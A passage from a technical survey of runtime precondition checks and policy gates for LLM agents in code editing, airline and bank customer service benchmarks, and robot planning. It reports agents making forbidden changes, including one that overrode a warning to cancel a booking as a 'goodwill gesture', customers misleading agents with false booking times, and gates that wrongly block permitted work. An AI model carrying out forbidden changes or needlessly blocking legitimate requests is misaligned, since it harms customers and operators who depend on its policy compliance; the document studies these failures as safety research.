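Whether that price is worth paying depends on what a wrong edit costs. Let $c$ be the cost of a refusal, usually a second look at the file and another attempt, and $L$ the cost of an edit in the wrong place. For single edits to changed files, refusing is better when

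$$0.023\,L > 0.49\,c,$$

which means that a wrong edit must cost about 21 times as much as a refusal. A good set of tests might expose the mistake within a few steps, and fuzzy matching would then be the better choice. For edits in several parts, the balance is very different. Even an editor that refused every one of them would do better than fuzzy matching once a wrong edit cost more than about 2.5 refusals.

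These calculations apply only when the file has changed since the agent read it. Althoubi introduced the changes deliberately and didn't measure how often such changes happen in real runs.

### SWE-agent's linter

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave the model a command for replacing a range of lines, such as `edit 404:407`. After every edit, the scaffold displayed the file again with its new line numbers, so the agent's own edits were less likely to leave it with outdated ones. The scaffold also ran a linter, a program that looks for errors in source code. If an edit introduced a serious error, such as broken syntax, the scaffold discarded the edit and showed the model the error. This check is closer to a postcondition than a precondition, but the rejected edit doesn't remain in the file.

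Using GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 tasks with the linter and 15.0% without it. It solved 10.3% when the model had no edit command and had to change files through the shell.

The linter seems to have raised the success rate, whereas blocking in the StateMirror trial didn't. This is probably because an editor without a linter accepts broken code without reporting a problem, so the agent continues with a damaged file. Yang and colleagues saw models edit the same few lines repeatedly after such a mistake. The linter reported these otherwise unreported errors, while StateMirror mostly replaced one error message with an earlier one. The difference between 18.0% and 15.0% is only nine tasks, though, so this comparison is weak evidence.

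The linter in the `tax` example might not have helped. The corrupted file would pass a syntax check, although a linter that also looks for undefined names could catch the error.

Agents also had trouble recovering from rejected edits. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs had at least one rejected edit. Attempts at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. Part of the drop may be because harder edits fail more often.

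The editor in *CODESTRUCT* (2026) needs neither line numbers nor quotations of the old code. The agent names the function or class it wants to change and supplies the new code, and the editor rejects edits with invalid syntax. With GPT-5-mini, replacing this editor with ordinary text edits lowered the success rate only from 62.0% to 60.6% but raised the cost by 38.7%. The StateMirror trial had a similar result. When a text edit fails because the quotation doesn't match, the agent gets an error and tries again, so a better editor mainly saves retries. It also saves some of the cost when no edit fails, because the agent doesn't have to repeat the old code.

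In Althoubi's benchmark, 12.7% of edits that identified a function by name changed the wrong one even in an unmodified file, because two functions had the same name. *CODESTRUCT* uses longer names that include the class, such as `QuerySet.delete`, which should prevent most of these errors.

### Whether better models remove the need

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may make too few of these mistakes for checks to still be worthwhile. StateMirror's live test seems to support this. In that test, StateMirror flagged 50 of 3,829 calls (1.3%), whereas people found false assumptions in 7.9% of the calls in the older logs.

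The two rates measure different things. The older rate counts errors that annotators confirmed after the calls had failed, including kinds that StateMirror can't detect. If StateMirror caught only 53% of bad calls, as it did in the successful older runs, its 46 confirmed warnings would correspond to about 86 bad calls, or 2.3%. The older sample also came from a different set of tasks and was mostly failed runs, which have more errors. About half of its errors were editor commands that the scaffold rejected, so redesigning the editor alone could change the rate considerably. The live test may also have covered only part of each run, since its 3,829 calls average about ten per task, while runs in the 79-task trial averaged 56 steps.

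The gap is large, so newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how many fewer. They are also weak evidence about the strongest models, because Qwen3.8-27B is fairly small.

Other benchmarks suggest that the remaining errors are of a different kind. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), the strongest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, each had only 8 to 30 cases of editing code before exploring it enough, compared with 144 to 298 for DeepSeek R1 and the Qwen3 models. When the strong models failed, they more often went back and forth between changes or lost track of the context. Weaker models still had trouble making edits, and Command-R+ made no successful edits in 46.8% of its runs.

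*BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, found errors in only 0.3% of file operations but 11.0% of terminal commands. The agents recovered from most tool errors within the same run. Nearly half of the terminal failures were Python `KeyError` or `TypeError` exceptions. A `KeyError` can occur when a script looks up a column that a table doesn't have. Such an error comes from a false assumption about the environment, but none of StateMirror's predicates covers the contents of a data file.

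Barbaste and colleagues report that Mistral's coding agent, Mistral Vibe, switched between April and July 2026 to an editor that requires a single exact match, and they take this as a sign that stronger models work better with strict tools. Their own correction weakens the example, because the earlier version had used fuzzy matching only to suggest close matches in error messages, never to apply an edit. The idea is still plausible, since a strict check will seldom wrongly block a model that quotes accurately.

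Some scaffolds rely on the model to follow rules they don't enforce. According to its description, OpenCode's edit tool returns an error if the model hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read, so the tool doesn't block edits to unread files.

StateMirror adds no tokens and usually takes a few milliseconds, so it can be worth running even when bad calls are rare, provided it seldom blocks good ones. Some errors also don't depend on the model's ability. In the example with `tax`, line 3 was the right line when the agent read the file.

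## Experiments with checks on database changes in customer service

In the coding experiments, most of the calls that StateMirror flagged would have returned an error anyway, so blocking them saved time but solved no extra tasks. Customer service is a better test of whether gates prevent wrong changes that would otherwise go unreported, because many of its tools make forbidden changes without returning an error.

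Most of the experiments use the airline domain of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a customer played by another language model. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy, and its tools can read and change a booking database. The benchmark scores each of the 50 tasks mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, so a single forbidden cancellation fails the task. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the agent has to refuse the customer's request in 24 of the tasks.

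### One cancellation

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, describe how a gate handled one of these refusals, task 38:

1. The customer asks to cancel a reservation and confirms when prompted.
2. The agent agrees and calls `cancel_reservation`.
3. The gate reads the reservation. The policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance. None of these is true.
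4. The gate rejects the call and gives the rule as its reason. The booking stays as it was.
5. The agent explains the four conditions to the customer, and the task passes.

Without the gate, the tool would have cancelled the booking. The policy document warns twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a softer check, which blocked a forbidden call the first time and warned the agent, but let the call run if the agent repeated it. In task 1, the agent read the warning and cancelled anyway as a "goodwill gesture", because the customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation.

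*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counts violations using hand-written reference rules, which omit the clause that insurance covers only certain reasons for cancelling. A gate with the same omission would let an insured customer cancel for any reason.

### Four gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues first ran the airline tasks without gates. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. They then added four gates, which block:

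- cancellations that the policy forbids;
- baggage changes that remove bags or charge the wrong price;
- changes to the number of passengers;
- changes to a record that the agent hasn't read.

| Agent | Runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 4.0 to 21.2 |
| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 4.1 to 21.3 |
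| gpt-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 0.4 to 20.8 |

The second row makes it unlikely that the first result came from lucky runs. It doesn't show that the gates would work as well on other tasks, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks both times.

The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all five runs rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. Most of the additional successful runs came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call, where successes rose from 18 to 43 out of 130 runs. On the other 24 tasks, they rose from 56 to 62 out of 120, which could easily be chance.

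In task 48, the customer gives a false booking time to make a cancellation look permissible. The gate uses the booking time in the database instead of the customer's claim. Agents with the gates solved this task in all 16 runs, while those without them solved it at most once in 16 runs.

The gpt-5.2 result is much less certain, because the interval almost includes zero and nobody has repeated the run. The gates rejected at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues take this as direct evidence that a stronger model still attempts forbidden changes. However, some of those rejections may have been false blocks, which were common for one of the gates.

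### Which blocks were right

Reddy and colleagues audited the gates by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution didn't make the blocked change, and as false if it did. The audit also covers a fifth gate, on changes to basic-economy tickets, that they left out of the main experiment.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | False | Change in success when removed |
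|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 |

All of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, compared with only 5% of the baggage gate's. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. The last column is weak support for this, since removing that gate lowered success by only 2 points, when the four gates together had raised it by about 12. Success also rose by 4 points without the passenger gate, even though that gate was right every time, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise. The 161 correct blocks are better evidence, because each one stopped a change that the reference solution doesn't contain.

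If a gate wrongly blocks a change that the correct final database includes, the agent can't pass the task however it words its request. Even a correct block doesn't guarantee success. In task 39, gpt-4o-mini was repeatedly rejected, didn't find a permitted alternative, and failed all five runs. With gpt-5.2, three tasks in which a gate fired had a lower success rate than before.

The audit's definition can also count a correct block as a false one. In task 32, the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes its flights. Zhang and colleagues' agent requested the flight change first, and their gate correctly refused it because the policy allows the change only after the upgrade.

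Yu and colleagues found a false block that a comparison with hand-written rules couldn't reveal. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows an upgrade to a better cabin. Both changes go through the same tool, and their gate blocked that tool for all basic-economy tickets. When they replayed recorded conversations, the hand-written rules would also have refused all 228 calls that the gate refused, because those rules contained the same mistake. The researchers noticed the problem only after a second model compared individual refusals with the full policy.

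A language model had written the rules for this gate from the policy, and many of its first attempts were much worse. For example, it turned the instruction to authenticate the customer before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups needed for authentication, so the agent could never have got past the start of a conversation. In a separate test, 8 of the model's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules would not have worked if they had been enforced without further checks.

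Yu and colleagues' compiler finds such defects by comparing each rule with the tools' definitions. They also run the finished rules on recordings of an agent without a gate and count the calls the rules would have blocked in successful conversations. In a telecom test, one rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model had turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Such a replay takes little effort and seems worth doing before any gate goes live.

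### Where gates added nothing

Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment in two settings where they expected no benefit. The first was τ²-bench's retail domain, whose tools already check many of their own preconditions. On eight tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without the gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the drop came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

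The second control was BFCL, a benchmark of function calling on which bad calls generally return an error. A gate that tested calls against the tools' definitions never fired in 200 tasks, so the difference between 52.5% success without it and 51.0% with it is run-to-run variation. BFCL is a weaker control than retail because its gate tested a different kind of precondition from the airline gates.

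The benefit of these checks also depends heavily on how often agents attempt something forbidden. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the tools would have carried out forbidden changes, but the agent rarely requested any, and only one of five trial gates fired. Reddy and colleagues got a gain of 30 points on eight airline tasks selected for having many violations, compared with 12.4 points on all 50.

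These results fit the explanation that a gate raises success when the tool doesn't enforce the rule, the database contains the facts needed to apply it, and the agent tries to break it. The benchmark must also be able to detect the violation, and here the retail result is misleading. Retail tools check an order's status but not whether the customer has agreed to a change, as the policy requires. Yu and colleagues found that without a gate, 30.8% of an agent's retail changes broke the policy, mostly because the customer hadn't confirmed them. Their gate cut this to 6.9%, while task success stayed about the same (52.4% without the gate and 50.2% with it).

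In 52 of the ungated agent's 239 successful conversations, the scoring didn't detect a violation, because the final database looks the same whether or not the customer agreed. The exact violation rates depend on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the gate reduced the violation rate from 13.6% to 5.3%.

### Later tests on the same benchmark

Three groups have since tested their own gates on τ²-bench. Zhang and colleagues used 16 rules that a model derived from the airline policy. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and covered airline, retail and telecom tasks together. The last column of the table shows whether the difference was statistically significant.

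| Study | Agent | Tasks | Without gate | With gate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Airline | 39% | 54% | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | Airline | 73.0% | 75.5% | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma-4-26B | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Airline | 22.8% | 46.8% | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma-4-26B | Retail | 52.4% | 50.2% | No |
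| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | All three domains | 72.7% | 70.9% | No |

The airline gain therefore also appears with other models and other people's rules, but not with every model, because some models rarely break the rules. Zhang and colleagues' rules would have caught a violation in 24% of Qwen3-235B's conversations but only 3.5% of Qwen3.6-35B's. The smaller model mostly made other mistakes, such as choosing the wrong flight or payment method in a change that the policy allowed. Likewise, Sankar and colleagues could confirm only 33 forbidden changes by their ungated agents, which left little for a gate to improve.

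A larger problem with the airline scores is that an agent whose every change was blocked could in principle score up to 48%, because the right outcome in 24 of the 50 tasks is an unchanged database. Yu and colleagues' gated Llama agent came close to this, with 46.8% success and an average of only 0.11 changes per conversation, down from 1.65. If Reddy and colleagues' tasks had the same split, gpt-4o-mini's 42.0% with gates is also below what blocking every change could achieve. The gains are still real, because refusing was the right answer in those tasks, but a weak agent's higher score doesn't show that it got better at completing the changes customers were entitled to. The results for Qwen3-235B (54%) and gpt-5.2 (71.6%) are more reassuring, since blocking every change couldn't produce them.

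Much of the gain in success may also be possible without blocking calls. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that never blocks a call but adds the relevant rules and facts to the result whenever the agent reads or changes a record. The policy was in the agent's prompt in every version.

| Qwen3-235B on airline tasks | Success | Forbidden changes carried out in 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 39% | 26 |
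| Rules and facts shown, nothing blocked | 52% | 4 |
| Warning, but a repeated call runs | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The three kinds of check had success rates too close to rank. Only the gate blocked every forbidden change, so the case for it depends on how much a company minds the four or eight that the other checks let through. Zhang and colleagues had adjusted two of their rules after comparing them with the benchmark's reference solutions, so their test tasks, like those of Reddy and colleagues, weren't entirely new.

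Reddy and colleagues note that their gates always gave a reason for rejecting a call, so some of the gain may have come from the reason rather than the block. Sankar and colleagues tested this by comparing a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and added a hint. The success rate was 68.9% with the bare refusal, 70.9% with the explanation, and 72.7% without any gate. The explanation helped four of the five models, but the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with it (71.2% against 75.9%). The message therefore seems to matter, but probably less than whether the agent attempts forbidden changes at all.

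### A gate on the workflow and a gate on the tool

Where the check is placed also matters. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) studied a bank's customer service using τ-Knowledge, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which the agent works from a large collection of bank documents. They looked at the rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity before it changes anything.

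The first agent followed a fixed workflow. Ordinary code assigned each turn of the conversation to a phase, such as triage, verification, planning or execution, and gave the model instructions and a limited set of tools for that phase. If the conversation reached execution before the customer's identity was verified, the code sent it back to verification.

This check controls only the move between phases. Suppose a customer begins with a general question about credit cards. The code assigns the conversation to an advisory phase, which skips verification because the agent only has to give information. The customer then asks for a new card, and the model issues the call that applies for one while the conversation is still assigned to the advisory phase. The code never tests whether the customer is verified, because the conversation hasn't entered the execution phase. The check depends on an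 inference about what the agent is doing, and when that inference is wrong, the change goes through without verification.

The second agent had no phases. Before running any call that would change something, the code checked only whether the agent had already made a successful `log_verification` call. If it hadn't, the code blocked the call and returned a message asking the agent to verify the customer first.

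| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Check tied to the workflow phase | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check tied to the tools that make changes | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the check on the tools, none of the agent's 467 calls that changed the database ran before verification. Unauthorised changes were as common with the workflow check as with no check. In another test, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and a search tool that often missed relevant documents, the workflow raised the number of tasks with an unauthorised change from zero to six.

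The fall in the success rate to 20.0% can't be blamed on the workflow's verification check alone, because the workflow also restricted the model's tools in each phase, forced certain kinds of reply and limited retries. The difference between 49.0% and 46.2% is well within chance, and Lim and colleagues tested the tool check with only one model and one run per task. Violations were also rare, at about four tasks in each of the first two rows. But the zero violations don't depend on a large sample as a success rate does, because the code makes an early change impossible as long as every call that changes the database passes through it.

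The tool check more than doubled the cost per task because verification made some conversations longer. Checks don't have to raise costs this much, since enforcing airline and retail rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) changed the average cost of model calls by less than 4%.

Written instructions were less reliable than the checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unauthorised change in 41.7% of tasks. Adding procedural guidance to its prompt lowered this to 15.6%, but also lowered its success rate from 25.0% to 15.6%.

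These figures come from conversations with simulated customers and can change a great deal with the choice of simulator. When gpt-4o-mini played the customer, Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised changes in 32.0% of tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the customer, the rate was 10.4%, and the written instructions, which had seemed to cut violations by two thirds, made no difference. Lim and colleagues think the weaker simulator did less to prompt the agent to check the customer's identity, so more conversations reached a change before the check had happened. The benefit of a gate with real customers could therefore be considerably larger or smaller than in these experiments, depending on how often those customers lead an agent towards a forbidden change.

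## Precondition checks in robot studies

The airline gate could look up the exact booking time in a database. No database records whether a kitchen drawer is open, so a robot's program has to estimate this from camera images and joint readings. The probe can therefore return a wrong answer, which `test -d archive` rarely does.

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes two more difficulties. People move objects and block doorways while the robot is working, and the robot's own actions often fail, as when a cup slips out of its gripper. Some mistakes also can't be undone. In an example from *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a robot that should heat some milk pours it over a sandwich and has no command that would put it back in the bottle.

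### A closed cabinet

Suppose a one-armed robot has to put a bowl in a cabinet and a tomato in the fridge. The fridge is open, but the cabinet is closed and the plan doesn't include opening it. The task and the preconditions below are simplified from *ConceptAgent* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2024).

| Planned step | Preconditions | Result if the robot carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the bowl | Hand is empty | Works |
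| 2. Place it in the cabinet | Hand holds something, cabinet is open | Fails because the cabinet is closed |
| 3. Pick up the tomato | Hand is empty | Fails because the hand still holds the bowl |
| 4. Place it in the fridge | Hand holds something, fridge is open | The bowl goes into the fridge |

One missing step spoils the three after it. The last is a silent failure, since both of its preconditions are true. The placing tool takes only a destination, so the robot puts down whatever it is holding. *RAIDER*'s list of preconditions would catch this, because it requires the robot to hold the particular object it is supposed to place. (*RAIDER* (2025) describes a system that detects and explains problems with robot actions, and uses the list as a baseline.)

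Adding "open the cabinet" just before step 2 doesn't help, because opening a door also requires an empty hand. The robot has to open the cabinet before picking up the bowl or put the bowl down again. In one of Rivera and colleagues' simulated runs, a robot carrying a credit card reached a closed drawer, left the card by the sink, opened the drawer and went back for the card.

### How often models leave out a step

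In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had 18 language models plan household tasks in two simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. They recorded why plans couldn't run, separating missing steps from other planning errors. The table covers the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, and its last column counts actions that the chosen object doesn't allow.

| Model | Plan ran | Goal reached | Missing step | Wrong order | Unsuitable object |
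|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 47 | 36 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54 | 42 | 39 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 60 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| o1-preview | 91 | 81 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the plans that couldn't run were missing a step, such as opening a box before taking an object out of it. A step in the wrong order also violates a precondition when the robot tries it, so a gate with exact information could have stopped nearly all of these failures. It could not have helped with plans that ran but missed the goal.

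These models are all old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. Even among them, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made far fewer of these errors on BEHAVIOR. The prompt included the initial state, so the model had the evidence it needed, and extra reasoning should help in that situation. The improvement was much smaller on VirtualHome, where 12.1% of o1-preview's plans had missing steps, compared with 15.1% of GPT-4o's. Neither simulator tests what happens when the description of the state is wrong.

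### Asking the model for a repair

Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, turn a violated precondition into a request for a corrective action. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes the next step of the plan in ordinary words.
2. A smaller model finds the closest match among the skills the robot has.
3. Ordinary code compares that skill's preconditions with the current state.
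4. If one is false, the system adds the error to the prompt, along with the task and the steps so far, and asks for an action that would fix it.

In one test, Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, had to prepare for a run. Its first attempt to walk failed because it wasn't standing, and the model proposed standing up. Later, the model again had to work out from the error that the robot needed a free gripper.

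The researchers varied the amount of detail in the error message. The shortest version was "Task Failed". A longer one named the violated precondition, and some versions added three examples of errors with their corrections. They compared CAPE with a planner that gets no feedback, one that tries the model's next most likely skills until one is possible, and SayCan, an earlier system. SayCan scores every skill by the likelihood the language model assigns it and whether the robot can currently do it. The version used here had perfect information about which skills were possible.

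| Method | VirtualHome: executable | VirtualHome: correct | Spot: executable | Spot: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 72.5% | 38.2% | 41.6% | 16.7% |
| Next most likely skill | 76.4% | 38.9% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
| SayCan | 100% | 28.9% | 83.3% | 28.3% |
| CAPE, "Task Failed" | 97.6% | 41.1% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| CAPE, cause named | 98.3% | 42.6% | 100% | 31.7% |
| CAPE, cause and examples | 98.6% | 47.0% | 100% | 45.0% |
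| The same, with a new rule for matching skills | 96.3% | 49.6% | 100% | 50.0% |

The simulated tests covered 100 household tasks in seven scenes, and the Spot tests covered six tasks in two scenes. A plan counts as executable if every step meets its preconditions.

SayCan's plans in VirtualHome always ran, but people judged fewer than a third of them correct. Raman and colleagues think that filtering out impossible actions can leave the planner stuck, because the action that would clear the obstacle, such as putting something down, may be possible but too unlikely for SayCan to choose. An error message makes that action more likely by giving the model a reason for it.

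More detailed error messages also helped. CAPE repaired 26% of precondition errors when the prompt contained only "Task Failed", 42% when it named the cause and 64% when it also included examples. Trying the next most likely skill repaired 4%. (These shares are calculated from the published counts, which treat an error as repaired if the plan advanced at least one step before the next error.) The added detail made a larger difference than in the customer-service tests, where explaining a refusal raised the success rate by only two points. This may be because a household robot can usually remove the obstacle, whereas an airline agent can't make a ticket refundable.

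The columns for correct plans show whether five people who read each plan in English thought it would accomplish the task, not whether the robot completed it. For the best version of CAPE on Spot, their agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is complete agreement. Raman and colleagues also assumed that every skill works once its preconditions hold. The Spot figures are therefore evidence about plans made for a real robot in real rooms, not about grasping or perception, and they come from only twelve runs per method. The 76.49% improvement over SayCan in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute improvement is about 22 points.

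### Preconditions written by a model

CAPE's preconditions come with the robot's skills, whereas Rivera and colleagues' ConceptAgent has a language model write them in PDDL. For each tool, the model receives a name, a description and a list of properties such as `isOpen` and `visible`. Before each call, ordinary code tests the preconditions against the robot's record of its surroundings. If any is false, the code cancels the call and returns the unmet conditions.

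To check the quality of these preconditions, an expert wrote 42 for the same ten tools. The model produced 38, of which 37 matched the expert's and one was wrong. Rivera and colleagues count six of the expert's preconditions as missing, although only five would be missing if each of the 37 matched a different one. An extra precondition can block valid calls. A missing one lets some bad calls through, but Rivera and colleagues point out that this leaves the agent no worse off than having no check.

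This result may not carry over to larger sets of tools. When Li and colleagues had models write both preconditions and effects, the best F1 score against expert definitions was 69.5% on BEHAVIOR and 48.9% on VirtualHome. Models tended to leave out preconditions about an object's state, which could let a robot reach into a closed cabinet.

Rivera and colleagues then tested the check on 40 simulated kitchen tasks with Llama 3.1 70B. They also tested it with a tree search, in which the model generates several plans and scores them before choosing an action.

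| Agent | Moderate tasks | Hard tasks | All 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Tree search | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Precondition check | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Both | 35% | 15% | 25% |

With the check alone, the agent solved five tasks instead of two, a difference that chance could explain. With both the check and the search, it solved ten, so the check may help more when an agent compares several plans. The search by itself scores plans without simulating them, so it presumably often chooses one that the environment won't allow. The simulator refuses many impossible actions even without the check, so much of the benefit probably came from the reasons that the check returned.

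A blocked action can also push an agent towards a poor solution. In one of the paper's runs, the agent had to clear a dining table and moved the objects to the countertop one at a time. The placing tool kept failing because the countertop wasn't visible, and each time the agent adjusted its position and tried again. When that didn't work for the lettuce, the agent put it on the floor and then did the same with the potato. The run still counted as a success because the table was clear.

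### Learning a precondition from a mistake

Chen and colleagues start with a planner whose list of preconditions is incomplete. Their system, LASP, lets the robot act and, if something goes wrong, uses a language model to work out which preconditions were missing.

In the milk example, the robot's pouring action doesn't require the target to be a container, so the planner chooses the sandwich as the target. The robot pours, and the system receives a description of the spill. GPT-4 lists possible causes and writes a new precondition, "the target of the pouring action must be a container". It translates this into `(is-container ?obj2)` and adds it to the planner. The planner doesn't have a suitable container, so GPT-4 also picks a cup from the objects in the kitchen. The new plan pours the milk into the cup. Because the precondition stays in the planner, the robot won't make the same mistake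 again, whereas CAPE's corrections apply only to the current plan.

LASP succeeded in 42 of 45 runs across nine simulated cases, including two cases with two missing preconditions each. On the longer tasks it did far better than Inner Monologue, which gives the error back to a language model and asks for a new plan:

| Task | Shortest plan | Inner Monologue | LASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve fruit | 2 steps | 100% | 100% |
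| Store fruit | 3 steps | 100% | 100% |
| Heat a sandwich | 10 steps | 20% | 100% |
| Heat milk | 13 steps | 20% | 85% |

LASP also had a conventional planner to put the steps in order, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of adding preconditions. The environment made the task easier by supplying the true properties of every object. GPT-4 wrote each error description from the conditions the robot had violated, so the descriptions gave a strong hint about which preconditions to add. LASP failed when GPT-4 wrote the right precondition in words but wrongly decided that the planner's existing properties could already express it.

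Learning from a first mistake is harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous when a real robot handles a hot pan. Other systems look for missing preconditions before the robot moves. In *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model that takes both images and text compares the plan with the scene. If a black cube blocks the hole where a peg should go, the model adds "the hole is not occupied" as a precondition, and the planner removes the cube first. In *VerifyLLM* (2025), a language model checks a plan a few steps at a time for missing prerequisites, to catch mistakes such as pouring water into an upside-down glass. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025), a language model turns the task into a formal goal for a conventional planner. If that planner finds no solution or an action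 fails, a language model proposes the actions instead, and the system checks the preconditions of each one.

### From a simulator to a real camera

The studies so far mostly gave the check a correct description of the state or assumed one. In *Reactive Long Horizon Task Execution via Visual Skill and Precondition Models*, Mukherjee, Paxton and colleagues (2020) had to estimate the state. Their system, which doesn't use a language model, controls a robot arm that builds a tower from four coloured blocks. They trained classifiers for predicates such as "the blue block is in the gripper" in simulation, where the correct answer is always available. Each classifier receives the arm's joint positions and a 3D point cloud from a depth camera, with the relevant blocks marked.

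Suppose the plan is to grab the green block, stack it on the red one, grab the blue block and stack it on the green one. If the blue block slips, the classifier finds that it isn't in the gripper, so the last step can't start. The program then goes back through the plan until it reaches a step whose preconditions all hold, here grabbing the blue block, and continues from there. If no earlier step qualifies, it makes a new plan. This happens when a block rolls out of reach and the robot first has to pull it closer. The program finds out whether a step worked only by checking the preconditions of the next step, much as in Hoare's rule for sequences.

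| Stacking four blocks | Simulation, 250 runs | Real arm, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 91.6% | 1 |
| Can go back and retry | 95.6% | 6 |
| Can also make a new plan | 98.0% | 8 |

In simulation, recovery added 6.4 points. On the real arm, the same method raised the number of successes in ten runs from one to eight, which is unlikely to be chance even with so few runs. The simulated arm rarely failed, so the checks had little to correct. A simulated test can therefore badly underestimate how much a check helps, at least when the real robot's actions are much less reliable.

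The most common cause of failure also differed. In simulation, it was the half-built tower hiding other blocks from the camera. On the real arm, it was the tower falling over and scattering blocks beyond the arm's reach. A check on the current state can report the second problem but can't fix it.

In Rivera and colleagues' physical trials, a Spot robot had to move randomly chosen objects, and it completed 20% of 30 trials. The plans were highly accurate and the robot always reached its destination. It failed because it couldn't locate or identify objects, and because it succeeded in only 6 of 13 attempts to put an object in its place. The 40% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the ten trials with the least clutter. Rivera and colleagues ran the physical trials with "standard feedback" and no tree search, so they probably didn't include the precondition check. Better preconditions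 would have made little difference anyway if the plans were already right.

In simulation, researchers can run hundreds of trials, compare every estimated predicate with the truth, and let the robot make mistakes safely. The system in *Action Contextualization* (Gupta, Yao and colleagues, 2024) runs each plan in a simulator, checks results such as "the cup is in the sink" after every action, and adjusts the plan before the real arm moves. However, this reveals a closed drawer only if the drawer is also closed in the simulator. *Verify2Act* (2026) uses a learned model to predict how the scene would change, and a second component scores the prediction before the robot acts. This avoids building a simulator for each decision, but a wrong prediction can lead the system to approve a bad plan.

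### When the predicate is an estimate

A camera-based check can block a valid action or allow an invalid one even when the precondition is correct. If a tower hides the blue block, the check may report that the block is missing and stop a valid action. If a glass door looks open, the check may let the robot drive into it. Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose each step of the 13-step milk plan has three preconditions, all true, and the check wrongly rejects each with a probability of 2%. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is $1-0.98^{39}$, or about 55%.

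Oloo and colleagues' system, VAP-TAMP, tries to detect when an estimate is unreliable. Before the robot picks up a cup, the system has to confirm that the cup is on the table, that the robot can reach it and that the gripper is empty. For each condition, it prompts a vision-language model with several wordings of the same question, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?", and takes the majority answer. If the answers differ, or the model responds that the view is insufficient, the robot moves to a viewpoint that the model suggests and the system queries the model again.

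Asking several times helps only with errors that vary between questions. If each answer were independently right 80% of the time, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But all five questions are about the same image, so a badly placed bowl could make all five answers wrong. The new viewpoint is the more important part of the design because it adds information. Running `ls` can help an agent more than thinking again for the same reason.

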